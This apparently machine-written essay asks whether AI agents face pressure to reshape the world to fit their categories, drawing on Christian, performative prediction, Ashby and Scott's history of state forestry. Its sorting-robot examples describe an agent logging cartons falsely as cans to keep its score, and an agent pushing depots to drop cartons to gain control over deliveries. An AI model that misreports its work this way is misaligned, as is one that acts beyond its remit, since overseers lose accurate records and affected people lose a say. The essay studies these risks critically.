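# Pressure on AI Systems to Reshape the World to Fit Their Own Categories

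## The question and the terms it needs

A system that sorts the world into categories will eventually encounter something that fits none of them. People can then change the categories or change the world to fit them, and governments and companies have long done both. Some writers on AI safety, the study of how advanced AI could cause harm and how to prevent it, worry that AI agents (systems that act on their surroundings to pursue an objective) would tend to change the world. Such agents might reshape environments, institutions or people to better fit their existing model of the world.

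A sorting robot in a recycling plant has two classes, bottle and can, and a bin for each. When a drinks carton comes down the belt, the robot can revise its categories by learning a new class. It can make an exception by passing the carton to a person. It can change the world by getting cartons removed from the supply, for example by sending fault reports to the depots upstream until they stop accepting cartons. Or it can falsify the reading by recording the carton as a can and dropping it in the can bin.

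Suppose 1,000 items an hour come down the belt, 50 of them cartons, and the plant scores the robot on the share of items it logs as sorted without human help.

| Response | What changes | Score | Cartons in the wrong bin, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn a new class | The categories | 100% | 0 |
| Pass cartons to a person | Nothing | 95% | 0 |
| Get cartons removed from the supply | The world | 100% | 0 |
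| Record cartons as cans | The record | 100% | 50 |

The only response that loses points is handing over to a person, which is probably what the plant's manager would want until somebody has decided what to do about cartons. Nobody could tell from the score alone whether a robot has learned about cartons, driven them out of the supply, or miscounted them.

Getting rid of the cartons need not be wrong, since a recycling plant may have good reason to refuse materials it cannot process. But it would be odd if the sorting robot made that decision, and the depots and the people who drink from cartons found out afterwards.

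### Categories, fit and misfits

A *category* is a class that an agent or institution uses to sort cases and decide what to do with them. For example, labeling an object in a picture "can" also determines which bin it goes to. A *metric* is a number used to score performance. *Fit* is how well a set of categories and metrics describes the cases it is applied to. One can measure fit by prediction error, which is how far the model's predictions are from what happens, or by the share of cases that must be handled as exceptions. These measures can disagree. A robot that records cartons as cans has no exceptions but is wrong about every carton.

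A *misfit* is a case or person that the categories in use describe badly or not at all. Brian Christian gives a small example in *The Alignment Problem*, a 2020 book about the effort to make AI systems do what people want (the passage is reprinted in SuperSummary's study guide to the book). A system has a model of a diner in which steak must be either entirely good or entirely bad. The diner orders a steak at six o'clock and turns down a second one at seven. Under that model, one of the two choices must be a mistake, so the system concludes that the diner is irrational. It keeps its model and discards the evidence against it, much as it does when the carton becomes a can. Christian, drawing on work by Smitha Milli and other researchers at Berkeley, calls this the road to disobedience, because a system that treats a person's choices as errors has grounds to overrule them.

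It is hard for a system to detect that something fits none of its categories. In a 2021 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Brian Christian on the alignment problem*, Christian said many misspecified models assume that there are, say, a thousand kinds of thing and that everything belongs to exactly one of them. A classifier built that way cannot answer "none of these", so it may label a carton a can with 90 percent confidence. Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani, at Oxford and Cambridge, found a way to use the same network to check how far to trust its answer. The operator runs the image through it repeatedly, each time with a different random part of the network switched off. If the answer stays the same, it deserves some trust. If it varies widely, the system cannot classify the image reliably and should slow down or call in a person.

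Ignoring that signal can be dangerous. Christian recounts the 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. The software had one class for cyclists and another for pedestrians, and it kept switching her between them, recalculating her path from scratch each time. Christian points out that the switching was itself a good reason to brake.

An *optimizer* is any process that searches among options for those that score higher on a metric. In AI, the optimizer can be the training procedure, which adjusts a system's internal parameters towards higher scores, or the trained agent, if that agent compares possible actions and picks the one it expects to score best. The difference affects what to look for, because training could favour a robot that sends many fault reports without the robot having anything like a plan to get rid of cartons. It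 could do so simply because robots that sent many reports ended up with fewer cartons and better scores.

### Two senses of legibility

The political scientist James C. Scott made *legibility* a technical term in *Seeing Like a State*, a 1998 book about large government schemes and why they failed. Legibility is how easily a central authority can read, count and compare what it governs. In Scott's account, the premodern state was "partially blind" because it had no detailed map of its land or people and no common measure for translating what it knew. Scott came to the idea while studying how states tried to settle nomads and other mobile peoples. *A big little idea called legibility* quotes a passage in which Scott describes coming to see these campaigns as attempts "to arrange the population in ways that simplified" taxation, conscription and the prevention of rebellion.

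"Arrange" is a stronger verb than "read". A state can send out better surveyors, or it can move people to where its existing surveyors will find them. Many of Scott's cases, which range from forests to surnames, are of the second kind. Legibility makes sense for any agent, as long as we specify which one. A belt carrying only bottles and cans is perfectly legible to the two-class robot, but if cartons are added, a person can still sort everything easily and the robot can't.

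AI policy documents use "legibility" for something else. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists it among ten principles for managing AI agents. There it means the capacity to represent an agent's decision-making (its planning, choice of tools and intermediate steps) in terms that operators, users and affected outsiders can follow. The paper sets legibility beside auditability, which is about whether people can reconstruct what an agent did, not whether they can understand it.

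Scott's state reads its subjects, whereas in the policy documents people read the machine. These two kinds of legibility can vary independently. A robot could remove the cartons from the region and keep a clear log, in plain English, of how it did so. *Seeing Like a Data Structure*, a 2024 essay on the security writer Bruce Schneier's website, describes the reverse. It argues that software now simplifies the world as officials used to do by hand, and that the result is often legible to some other person or program but "not to the person who actually is in charge".

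Clear logs would help an overseer catch the carton scheme, but they would not remove the reason for it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in their ten principles, which cover agents that malfunction or fall into the wrong hands but not agents that pursue misaligned goals while working exactly as their engineers built them. The carton-removing robot is in the second group, since nothing in it is broken.

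### Three reasons for one act

Suppose the plant lets the robot's software approve or refuse deliveries, and the software refuses every load with cartons in it. The score goes up because there are no more handovers. The categories apply cleanly because everything on the belt is now a bottle or a can. The software also gains some control over what enters the plant, which would be useful for almost any goal, including ones unrelated to cartons.

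An observer who saw only the refusals could not tell which of these explained them, but changing the circumstances would help. If the plant began to pay a bonus for every carton, an agent that maximised its metric would start accepting cartons and might log the same one twice. An agent disposed to keep its categories clean would keep refusing them and forgo the bonus. An agent that sought power for other reasons would resist losing its veto, and might not care which items came down the belt.

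In practice, agents will mostly pursue clean categories as a means to a higher score. Hardly anyone builds an agent to value tidiness for its own sake, but many agents score better when the world fits their categories. This makes the pressure less strange than it first appears and easier to remove, since changing the scoring may be enough.

### Christian's warning

In the conclusion of *The Alignment Problem*, as quoted by SuperSummary, Christian warns that people could lose control of the world to models, more than to AI or machines as such. By models, Christian means "formal, often numerical specifications for what exists and for what we want", which are categories and metrics in the vocabulary above. The chapter opens with an everyday example in which a thermostat in a cold room keeps the heat on and Christian wakes up sweating in another room.

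Christian was blunter in an interview a few months after publication. Christian found something haunting in a model "powerful enough to essentially enforce the limits of its own understanding", which makes the world conform to its impoverished picture when the model should adapt to the world. Asked about the book's closing pages, Christian began with the statistician George Box's remark that all models are wrong but some are useful. A wrong model becomes dangerous, Christian said, when it can make itself right by "terraforming reality to match the simplifications of the model". Christian's example was a car that has no concept of jaywalking and kills jaywalkers until there is no more jaywalking.

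This picture is memorable but weak evidence. In the real crash of 2018, a woman died and the model remained wrong. Even in the imagined version, nobody has trained the car to reduce jaywalking, and the car gains nothing from reducing it that would make it more likely to do so again. The better fit between model and world is a by-product. It can still do lasting damage, because engineers no longer see the errors that would have led them to add a missing class. But the example does not show an agent with a reason to make the world fit its model.

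Christian also extends the warning beyond AI to economies that people steer by quarterly profit or GDP per capita while the sea level, which nobody included in the objective, rises. The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, was not fully persuaded. He said everyone has known for years that profit and the climate conflict, and that the problem persists because particular groups gain from it and the majority loses the political fight. Christian conceded the point. It is a serious objection because a bad metric can outlive its usefulness when somebody profits from it, even if models have no tendency to entrench themselves.

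In the book's conclusion, however, Christian expects the dominance of "the easily quantified and the rigidly procedural" to weaken to some degree as people gain systems that can understand intentions as well as explicit commands. If a robot can learn what a carton is from one example, there is much less reason to remove cartons from its surroundings.

### Four conditions

To get from a warning to a claim that evidence could count against, one has to say when the pressure should appear. An agent has reason to reshape the world to fit its categories, and can be expected to act on it, when four things hold:

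1. Better fit raises the agent's score.
2. The agent can influence what it measures.
3. Its training leads it to use that influence.
4. Doing so costs the agent less than improving its model.

The first fails for a robot that earns full marks for handing cartons over. Designers can also make the agent's behaviour depend less strictly on the score. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others at Berkeley proposed inverse reward design, in which, as Christian explains it to 80,000 Hours, the agent treats the stated reward only as evidence of what its designer wants. A robot built this way would allow for the likelihood that whoever wrote the scoring rule was thinking of bottles and cans, and it would ask when it came across a carton.

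The second depends largely on what the agent is connected to. A robot arm that cannot send messages or influence deliveries cannot reduce the number of cartons, but it can still misrecord them.

The third condition is easy to overlook. If a robot's makers train it on a fixed set of photographs and then freeze it, nothing it does during training can alter the next photograph, so it is never rewarded for changing the supply. The same robot could instead go on learning at the plant, with fault reports among its possible actions and a score that reflects next week's deliveries. It can influence the supply in both cases, but only the second kind of training could teach it to do so. Christian's imaginary car fails this condition. So do cases in which people adapt to software's categories unprompted and for their own reasons. *Seeing Like a Data Structure* mentions restaurants whose owners have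 named them "Thai Food Near Me" to suit the search function of mapping apps.

The fourth compares what two options require. A new class needs labelled pictures of cartons, a round of retraining and a third bin, while a fault report needs almost nothing. Only effects recorded in the agent's score count, and the score leaves out the depots' lost trade and the households with nowhere to take their cartons. Some researchers have tried to make such effects count by penalising an agent's side effects. Victoria Krakovna, Jan Leike and their collaborators at DeepMind built small grid worlds to test these penalties. In one of them the agent can push boxes but not pull them, so a box in a corner stays there. With a suitable penalty, Christian reports, the agent pushes a box into a corner only when it has no other way to finish the level. Christian found this encouraging but thought the step to real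 settings "far from obvious". Anyone can list the moves that can't be undone in the grid, but for a region's supply of drinks cartons, somebody would first have to decide which changes count.

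## Why changing the world can pay better than improving the model

Sending a fault report takes a sorting robot less work than learning a new class. The comparison also depends on how much each option raises the score, and getting rid of the awkward cases can raise it more than any achievable improvement to the model. Performative prediction, a branch of machine-learning theory, makes this comparison exact.

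### Predictions that change what they predict

Most machine learning assumes that a model has no effect on the data it will be used on. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) drops that assumption. It calls a prediction performative when the prediction changes the outcome it is about. For example, if a bank's model rates an applicant as likely to default, the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes the payments harder to meet and the applicant more likely to default.

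Economists had worried about this long before. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an authoritative forecast of the economy would change what people did and so make itself wrong. *Performative Prediction*, a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) with the same main title as the earlier paper, describes the 1954 reply by Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon. If the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps, at least one forecast will come true even after everybody has read it.

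The modern version needs a little notation. Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The *distribution map* D(θ) gives the data that the world produces once model θ is in use. Risk(θ, D) is the model's average loss, or penalty for error, on data D. In ordinary machine learning D stays fixed. Here the quantity of interest is the *performative risk*, the model's average loss on the data that its own use brings about:

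PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

Since θ appears twice on the right, there are two ways to bring the total down. If φ is the model in use today, then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The term before the bracket is the new model's error on today's data, and lowering it is *learning*. The bracket is the change in error caused by the shift in the data, and making it negative is *steering*. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the equation a tautology, and it is one, since two of its terms cancel, but it lets us separate the effect of learning on the error from the effect of steering.

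### The arithmetic of a changed population

A music app predicts whether each of its 1,000 users will finish the next song. Half are steady listeners whose tastes hardly vary, and the app gets 10% of its predictions about them wrong. The other half are eclectic, and the app gets 40% wrong for them. The overall error rate is 25%.

The app's engineers could build better features, the facts about a user that a model takes as input. If these cut the error on eclectic listeners to 30%, the overall error falls to 20%. If eclectic listeners instead shrink to a tenth of all users, the overall error falls to 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 40% = 13%, even though the model is no better at predicting anyone.

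| | Steady listeners | Eclectic listeners | Error | Correct predictions, one per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 500 | 500 | 25% | 750 |
| Better features | 500 | 500 | 20% | 800 |
| Eclectic listeners leave | 500 | 56 | 13% | about 484 |
| Eclectic listeners become steady | 900 | 100 | 13% | 870 |

In the accounts above, the better features lower the learning term by 5 points, from 25% to 20%, and leave the steering term at zero. Changing the mix of users leaves the learning term at 25% and makes the steering term −12 points. A much smaller change in the mix would match the better features, because the error falls to 20% once eclectic listeners are down to a third of the users.

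The last column of the table shows that an app scored on its number of correct predictions would not improve its score by driving people away, since it would lose more than a third of those predictions. But converting eclectic listeners into steady ones raises the score more than better features do on either metric. A designer who notices the departures and changes the metric to discourage them would therefore still leave an incentive to convert listeners.

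Steering also makes later learning less worthwhile. When half of the users were eclectic listeners, the better features were worth 5 points. Once that share falls to a tenth, the same features are worth 1 point, and the engineers have fewer examples to build them from. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes a similar pattern called a "sampling feedback loop", in which decisions change the relative sizes of groups over successive rounds of training until, in extreme cases, one group vanishes from the data. Something similar happens to a lender that never finds out whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining only on the people a model accepted can misguide the process and undermine the guarantee that it will settle.

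Fybish and Susnjak also give two medical cases in which a model's accuracy is a poor guide to whether its influence is good. One model predicts which patients will soon be readmitted to hospital. If staff follow up on a patient it flags and this helps the patient stay well, the flag counts as an error. The other model predicts which patients will die. If doctors withdraw life-saving treatment because of a poor forecast and this contributes to the patient's death, the forecast counts as correct.

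### Stable models and optimal models

The usual response to shifting data is to retrain the model on recent data. This tends to lead to a *performatively stable* model, one that no other model beats on the data its own use produces. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest performative risk. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber. Its owner sees no reason in the data to change it, but a better model may exist that would produce data nobody has seen.

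Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin. To put numbers to their formula, suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time when left alone, and publishing a forecast above 50% raises that chance by a fifth of the gap between the forecast and 50%. A forecast of 70% then produces 74% heads. The forecaster retrains and announces 74%, which produces 74.8%, and the process settles at the stable forecast of 75%, which matches the actual frequency of heads. Its average squared error is 0.1875.

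The optimal forecast is about 83%. It makes the coin land heads about 77% of the time, so it is wrong by nearly 7 points, and anyone who checked it against the results would want to lower it. Yet its average squared error is only 0.183, because the exaggerated forecast makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. This reduces the error by more than being wrong about the odds increases it.

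Retraining brought the coin's forecaster close to the stable point quickly, shrinking the gap from 5 points to 1 to 0.2. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges in general when ε < γ/β. Here ε measures how far the data move when the parameters move by a given amount, β measures how much a move in the data changes the slope of the loss, and γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards as the parameters leave their best value. The condition means that a change to the model shifts the data so little that the correction needed is smaller than the original change. Each round of retraining then multiplies the remaining gap by at most εβ/γ, which is below one, so the gap shrinks towards zero.

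When the condition fails, retraining may never settle. In one of their examples, every outcome is 0 if the model's single parameter is at least a half, and 1 if it is lower. If the parameter starts at 1, every outcome is 0, so retraining moves the parameter to 0. Every outcome is then 1, so retraining moves it back to 1, and the cycle repeats forever. Jumps like this occur in practice. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) give the example of public schools in Wisconsin that offer help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. The actual chance of graduating jumps at the cutoff because that is where the help starts.

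Farina and Perdomo also found a way to avoid the condition. A *no-regret* algorithm is one whose average loss over time is eventually no worse than that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. Common versions of gradient descent, which adjusts parameters in small steps, have this property. If the learner picks at random among all the models such an algorithm has produced, the mixture is close to stable, and gets closer the longer the algorithm runs, however people respond to the predictions. This suggests that ordinary training methods move towards stability in a very wide range of settings, which is reassuring for anyone worried about runaway feedback. But the stable mixture may still be a poor one, because the hindsight comparison uses only data that the learner's own models produced.

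Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models lie close together when the data respond weakly and the loss is not very sensitive to the data. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives a case in which the stable model is the worst one available. In a numerical version, the model is a single number θ, deploying it puts every data point at z = 0.75θ, and the loss is θ²/2 − θz. Starting at θ = 1 gives a loss of −0.25 (lower is better). Retraining on the resulting data gives θ = 0.75, with a predicted loss of −0.28, but deploying that model moves the data again and the actual loss is −0.14. The convergence condition holds throughout, and each further round raises the actual loss as θ approaches the stable value of 0, where the loss is 0, the highest possible.

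Miller and colleagues conclude that a learner has to anticipate its effects on the data to find the optimum. This is hard because data gathered under one model are generally of little use for predicting what would happen under another. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), one can confirm that a model is stable by retraining it on the data it brings about and seeing whether it changes, but confirming that it is optimal requires comparing it with every other model, each judged on the data it would bring about.

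### Performative power

How much an agent stands to gain by steering depends on how far it can move people. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, turned this into a measure for firms that run algorithms on large numbers of users. *Performative power* is the largest average change that a decision-maker can cause in a population by changing its algorithm:

P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

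U is the set of people, and F is the set of algorithms the firm could deploy. For each person u, z(u) is that person's data now, and z_f(u) is what the data would be if the firm switched to algorithm f. Dist measures how far apart the two are, E averages over chance, the sum runs over everyone in U, and "sup" is the largest value that the algorithms in F could reach or approach.

Suppose a video platform can choose among three new ranking rules, which would change the time a typical viewer spends on political videos by 2, 5 or 9 minutes a day. Its performative power over that habit is the largest change, 9 minutes. Changes in opposite directions do not cancel. If half of the viewers watched 9 minutes more and half watched 9 minutes less, performative power would still be 9 minutes. If we count only whether a user stays or goes, the music app has a performative power of at least 0.44, because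 it can drive out 444 of 1,000 people.

Hardt and colleagues use P to limit how much steering can add. Let L be the most that the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. A firm that only trains on existing data has a performative risk at most 4LP above the optimum. No algorithm moves the average person further than P from where they are now, so the data under any two algorithms are at most 2P apart. Evaluating a model on the wrong one of those two datasets therefore misstates its risk by at most 2LP. Comparing the trained model with the optimal one involves two such errors, which gives 4LP. If a minute of viewing changes the loss by at most 0.01 and P is half a minute, steering can't improve on learning by more than 0.02.

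A firm with no performative power can only learn. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare it to a price taker, a seller too small to affect the market price. But high performative power doesn't guarantee that a firm can gain by steering people. The firm may be able to change their behavior a great deal without any of the possible changes improving its score.

In a simple model studied by Hardt and colleagues, a platform has the most power over people when they have nowhere else to go, and none when the alternative is just as good. People in the model adapt to an algorithm to get a favourable decision, as when video makers change their videos to rank higher. They will spend up to the value of that decision minus the value of their next best option. If promotion on the platform is worth $100 to a maker and a rival service is worth $70, the platform can get the maker to spend up to $30 on adapting.

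A single rule for everybody does not usually change each person's behaviour as much as possible, since some people already satisfy it and others cannot. A firm that can set a separate rule for each person can change everyone's behaviour as much as possible, so personalisation maximises performative power. This matters for AI agents that deal with people one at a time.

Competition reduces a firm's power to shift the population. If two firms offer perfect substitutes, the power of each falls to zero at equilibrium. This result assumes that neither firm will run at a loss and that people are fully informed, rational, and switch freely to whichever firm offers the better deal. Few users of real platforms fit that description. The paper also considers many firms that share users evenly and have the same objective. As their number grows, they approach a stable point because none can shift the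 population alone. If they collude, they regain the monopolist's power and can move to the optimal point. Perhaps the same would happen without any agreement if they all handed their decisions to copies of one AI agent.

Hardt and colleagues explicitly say that a platform can steer people's behavior to make it more predictable. For example, it could reward video makers for consistency, so that the audience for each new video becomes easier to forecast. That would be a mild commercial version of the pressure on the eclectic listeners. Researchers can use experiments on live services to study whether real platforms have enough power to do this.

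### Ashby's law of requisite variety

An older counting argument leads to a similar conclusion. W. Ross Ashby was an English psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), he describes regulation as a game based on a table of outcomes. Each row is a disturbance, each column is a response available to the regulator, and each cell holds the resulting outcome. When a disturbance occurs, the regulator picks a response, trying to keep the outcome the same every time.

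Suppose no outcome appears twice in any column, so a regulator with only one response would pass on every difference between disturbances. To keep the outcome constant, the regulator must then use a different column for each row, which is impossible if there are more rows than columns. With r rows and c columns, it cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below r/c. In logarithms, the variety of the outcomes is at least the variety of the disturbances minus the variety of the responses. For example, sixteen equally likely disturbances have 4 bits of variety, because four yes-or-no distinctions separate 16 cases. Four responses have 2 bits, so at least 2 bits of variety must remain in the outcomes.

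Suppose items reach a robot arm at any of 16 positions across a belt, and the arm can push an item back towards position 1 by 0, 4, 8 or 12 places. It can bring every item into the first four positions, but no closer together. To deliver them all to position 1, it needs either 16 different pushes or fewer starting positions. Having fewer starting positions helps only if they suit the pushes the arm has. A rail upstream that let items through only at positions 1, 5, 9 and 13 would solve the problem completely. A rail that let them through only at positions 1, 2, 3 and 4 would cut the variety by the same amount but wouldn't help, because the arm has no pushes that bring items from those four positions together.

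Ashby lists some options for a regulator that is too small for its task. It can lower its standards, enlarge its repertoire, or discover a constraint, meaning a regularity that makes the disturbances less varied than they seemed. Discovering a constraint is a form of learning. The rail instead imposes a new constraint, as does removing the cartons from the supply.

The law assumes that the table is fixed and that the regulator has no influence over which disturbances arrive. Ashby thought the law limited a dictator's power of regulation to one man-power, and named Hitler as the example. But a dictator can also make the population more uniform, which lets the same one man-power regulate more of it.

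The law also assumes that different disturbances lead to different outcomes unless the regulator acts. But the surroundings often absorb some of the variety on their own, and Ashby gives a corrected formula that subtracts this too. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* illustrates the correction with a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its random movement, yet still finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment. The law also doesn't distinguish harmless variation from harmful variation. If the bin at the end of the belt is four positions wide, the arm with four pushes is good enough.

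Ashby wrote that the law of requisite variety "owes nothing to experiment", since it is a fact about how one can fill in a table. Dewhurst (1991) criticizes the law for this in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calling it a limited tautology and warning that people who treat it as an empirical truth may miss options when designing controllers. The warning is fair, because although the law identifies a shortage of responses, an engineer still has to find out whether a particular agent faces one and whether the variation left over does any harm.

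### Having a route and taking it

This mathematics doesn't show that a trained system will find the steering route or use it. The retraining forecaster, for example, does neither. In each round it calculates how its error would change if the forecast moved and the coin stayed the same. Because this calculation leaves out the coin's response to the forecast, the forecaster stops at 75% and can't find out that 83% would score better. It shifts the coin from 70% heads to 75% only as a by-product.

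A learner could discover the better score if its developers tried different forecasts and kept whichever did best after the coin had responded. Companies do something similar in A/B tests, giving two groups of users different versions of a product and adopting the version that does better. A team might build every version by ordinary retraining and still end up steering its users, because any useful change a version causes in them improves its test results. A learner could also find the better score by modeling the response. Miller and colleagues propose a learner that first estimates how each possible model would change the data, then picks the best model according to that estimate. An agent that could predict the effects of its own actions might do the same without being designed to.

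The basic framework also omits factors that would matter to a real agent. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that it has no memory, so the population reacts to each model as if it were the first. Real listeners might take years to change their tastes, or resent the attempt and leave. Performative risk also doesn't count the effort of steering or the harm it does, so the strategy with the lowest risk may be too slow, difficult or harmful to be worthwhile. Even so, researchers have seen some learners steer in experiments.

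## How states made forests, land and people readable

Governments changed the world to suit their records long before machine learning, and some of the effects have had two centuries to appear. In *Seeing Like a State*, James C. Scott describes how this tends to happen. An administration needs something, such as a steady income from timber, and its officials write a description that leaves out whatever is irrelevant to that need. They act on the description, and over the years their actions make the place more like it. The things they left out then become scarce, and some of them turn out to matter.

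### The forest as a timber account

Scott's leading example is German forestry, which began with a shortage of wood. Around 1700 the mines of Saxony had plenty of ore but were running out of wood to smelt it. Forstwirtschaft in Deutschland, a website about German forestry, reports that the old forests near the mines had disappeared completely, because people had cut trees for decades without replacing them. In 1713 Hans Carl von Carlowitz, a mining administrator, published the first comprehensive case for sustainable forestry, in which people cut no more than will grow back.

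To follow that rule, foresters have to know how much wood a forest holds. According to Scott, they developed ways to measure this between about 1765 and 1800, mainly in Prussia and Saxony. In Johann Gottlieb Beckmann's method, assistants walked through a sample plot in a line, carrying nails in five colours, one for each size of tree. They put a nail of the matching colour in every tree, then counted the leftover nails to work out how many trees of each size the plot held. Foresters also made tables of how much wood a standard tree of each size contained. A plot with 600 trees of half a cubic metre each, for example, holds 300 cubic metres of timber. Villagers used the same forest for fodder, firewood, berries, medicines and game, but the tables left these uses out.

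Tables like these are least accurate in an old forest where trees of many ages and species grow together. Foresters made better tables, but they also changed the forest. They cleared the undergrowth, felled the mixed stands, and planted Norway spruce or Scots pine in rows, all of one age. Suppose a district has 80 equal plots and spruce takes 80 years to mature. If the foresters fell and replant one plot a year, the district will eventually contain one plot of every age and yield about the same amount of timber every year. An official could then forecast the district's income without visiting the forest.

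The forecast improves here because the forest has changed, so this is steering. But it is hard to say how much the foresters cared about the forecast. Spruce grows fast and sells well, so they would have had good reason to plant it even if their tables had been perfectly accurate.

The first crop did very well. According to Scott, problems appeared with the second, about a century after the first planting. Clearing away undergrowth and dead wood had removed insects, birds and mammals that helped to keep the soil fertile. Trees of the same age and species fell together in storms and gave pests an unbroken supply of food. Scott cites the forester Richard Plochmann, who estimated that production fell by 20 to 30 percent after two or three generations of pure spruce. Foresters then tried to restore some of what they had removed. They hung nesting boxes for birds, and schoolchildren raised ant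 colonies.

### Did the forests collapse?

In 1923 a German forester named Wiedemann reported the decline Scott describes, with large areas of second- and third-generation spruce in Saxony growing poorly and looking unhealthy. Researchers blamed insects, air pollution and monoculture, the growing of a single species. But the forester Julian Evans, in *The sustainability of wood production in plantation forestry*, concludes that much of the problem came from planting spruce on unsuitable sites. In a later FAO review, *Evidence of productivity changes*, he adds that further investigations did not confirm an extensive problem. By the end of the twentieth century, European forests were generally growing faster than they had 50 years earlier.

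Carbon dioxide in the air and nitrogen in the rain both act as fertiliser, so some of that growth would have happened however foresters managed the trees. Better planting stock also helped. Long-term trials are a fairer test of monoculture. European research stations began these in the 1870s and 1880s, and the first results showed that on many sites pure spruce produced far more wood than mixed stands.

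Evans's two reviews also cover plantations outside Europe, where yields have gone both ways.

| Plantation | Change in yield | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| South Australia, radiata pine | Second crop about 30% lower; later crops better than the first | Burning and weeds at first; better methods and trees by 1990 |
| China, Chinese fir | Second crop about 10% lower; third up to a further 40% lower | Workers burned or carried off almost everything that was left after felling |
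| Swaziland, patula pine, most of the forest | Third crop 11% higher than the second | Workers left branches on the ground and added no fertiliser |

The Chinese figures mean the third crop could be little more than half the size of the first, so declines as bad as the one Scott describes do happen. The declines seem to depend heavily on whether the branches and leaves stay on the site. This supports part of Scott's argument, because a timber account omits branches and leaves. It also suggests an easier remedy than giving up monoculture. South Australia's foresters found out what they had been leaving out, changed their methods, and went on growing pine.

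The evidence is thin, however. FAO counts only four major studies worldwide of yields over successive crops, and says the older ones may be biased towards places with problems. These studies also measure wood, the one thing the simplified forest was meant to supply. A plantation with excellent yields may still have few birds and nothing for villagers to gather.

But villagers' own uses sometimes harmed the forest. Raking up fallen leaves, for example, deprived the soil of nutrients, and FAO lists the end of the practice among the reasons European trees now grow faster. The forests that planners replaced were often already in poor condition. Hölzl and Oosthoek's *State Forestry in Northern Europe* reports that the German states were among the first places in Europe where forest area stopped shrinking and began to grow, and that such turning points often coincided with the arrival of state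 forestry.

The two historians agree with Scott that foresters wanted control over land and people as well as timber. But they point out that no central administration ever ran Germany's forests, except under the Nazis and in communist East Germany. Germany's many states and foresters disagreed with one another. Some German foresters were warning about disease and exhausted soil by the 1880s. In Sweden, Henrik Hesselman, who directed the state's forestry research institute, thought planted monocultures unprofitable and argued in the 1920s that mixed forests were the rational way to raise yields. Swedish forestry nevertheless turned strongly to monoculture after the Second World War, when fertiliser that made up for poor soil and machines that suited uniform stands had made it cheaper.

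### Fields and surnames

Before modern land registers, many European rulers taxed whole communities and left the villagers to divide the bill, because no official could keep track of who held what. A cadastral map solves this by showing each plot and who owes tax on it. But it cannot easily show a meadow that several families share, or strips of land that a village redistributes every few years. In *Seeing Like a State*, Scott argues that this gave states a reason to favour individual ownership, which changed landholding into a form the map could show.

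Surnames worked in much the same way. A permanent surname lets a clerk connect a tax record to a birth record without asking the neighbours who somebody is. In 1849 the Spanish governor of the Philippines, Narciso Clavería, ordered people to take surnames from a printed catalogue. Officials sent different pages to different towns, so in some places nearly everyone's surname began with the same letter.

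People can also respond to an official measure in ways that make it less accurate. From 1798 to 1917 France taxed houses by their doors and windows, since an assessor could count these from the street and bigger houses usually had more of them. Country people began to build houses with as few openings as possible. The state could make up the lost revenue by raising the rate, but Scott writes that the dark, airless rooms harmed people's health for more than a century. The tax also made the number of doors and windows a poorer guide to the size of a house.

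### Local knowledge and the four conditions

Local people often know how to handle what officials leave out. *Local knowledge* is practical knowledge of a place or trade that is hard to write down as general rules. Scott calls it metis, after a Greek word for cunning. One of Scott's examples is the harbour pilot. A captain can cross an ocean with charts and general rules of navigation, but hands over to a pilot near port because the pilot knows the local currents and sandbanks. Formal systems tend to depend on such knowledge more than their designers realise. When Paris taxi drivers protested by obeying every traffic regulation, traffic came to a halt.

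Most simplification does limited damage. Scott argues that the great disasters of state planning needed four conditions together:

1. *Administrative ordering* of nature and society, meaning the maps, registers and standard units that make large schemes possible.
2. *High-modernist ideology*, an extreme confidence that experts can redesign society on scientific lines.
3. An authoritarian state that is willing and able to use force.
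4. A civil society too weak to resist.

German forestry had the first and much of the second, and at worst it produced a disappointing crop of spruce. Tanzania had more of all four in the 1970s. The economist Brad DeLong (1999) recounts from Scott's book, in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, that President Julius Nyerere's government moved five million farmers and their families into new villages between 1973 and 1976. Nyerere wanted to give them schools, hospitals and clean water, which are hard to provide to scattered homesteads. But many farmers ended up on poor soil near a road, too far from their fields to guard the crops, and crowding people and livestock together encouraged disease. A stronger state would have done more damage. People ran away, smuggled and complied slowly, and Scott gives them some of the credit for limiting the harm.

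By the higher estimates, the collectivisation of Soviet farming killed about ten million people. The farms were inefficient, but the state could now decide what they grew, hold down rural wages and take a large share of the grain. Scott therefore calls collectivisation a success for Stalin as a means of appropriation and control. A metric that counted only grain delivered to the state could have risen while people in the countryside starved.

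### What Scott concedes and what critics dispute

Scott would keep maps and registers, because he accepts that public health and welfare depend on the same knowledge as taxation and conscription. A state has to be able to find people to vaccinate them, for example. The book also gives a grim example of how such knowledge can be used, a 1941 map by Amsterdam's statistical office showing where the city's Jews lived. Officials had collected the information for ordinary purposes, and the German occupiers used it to deport people.

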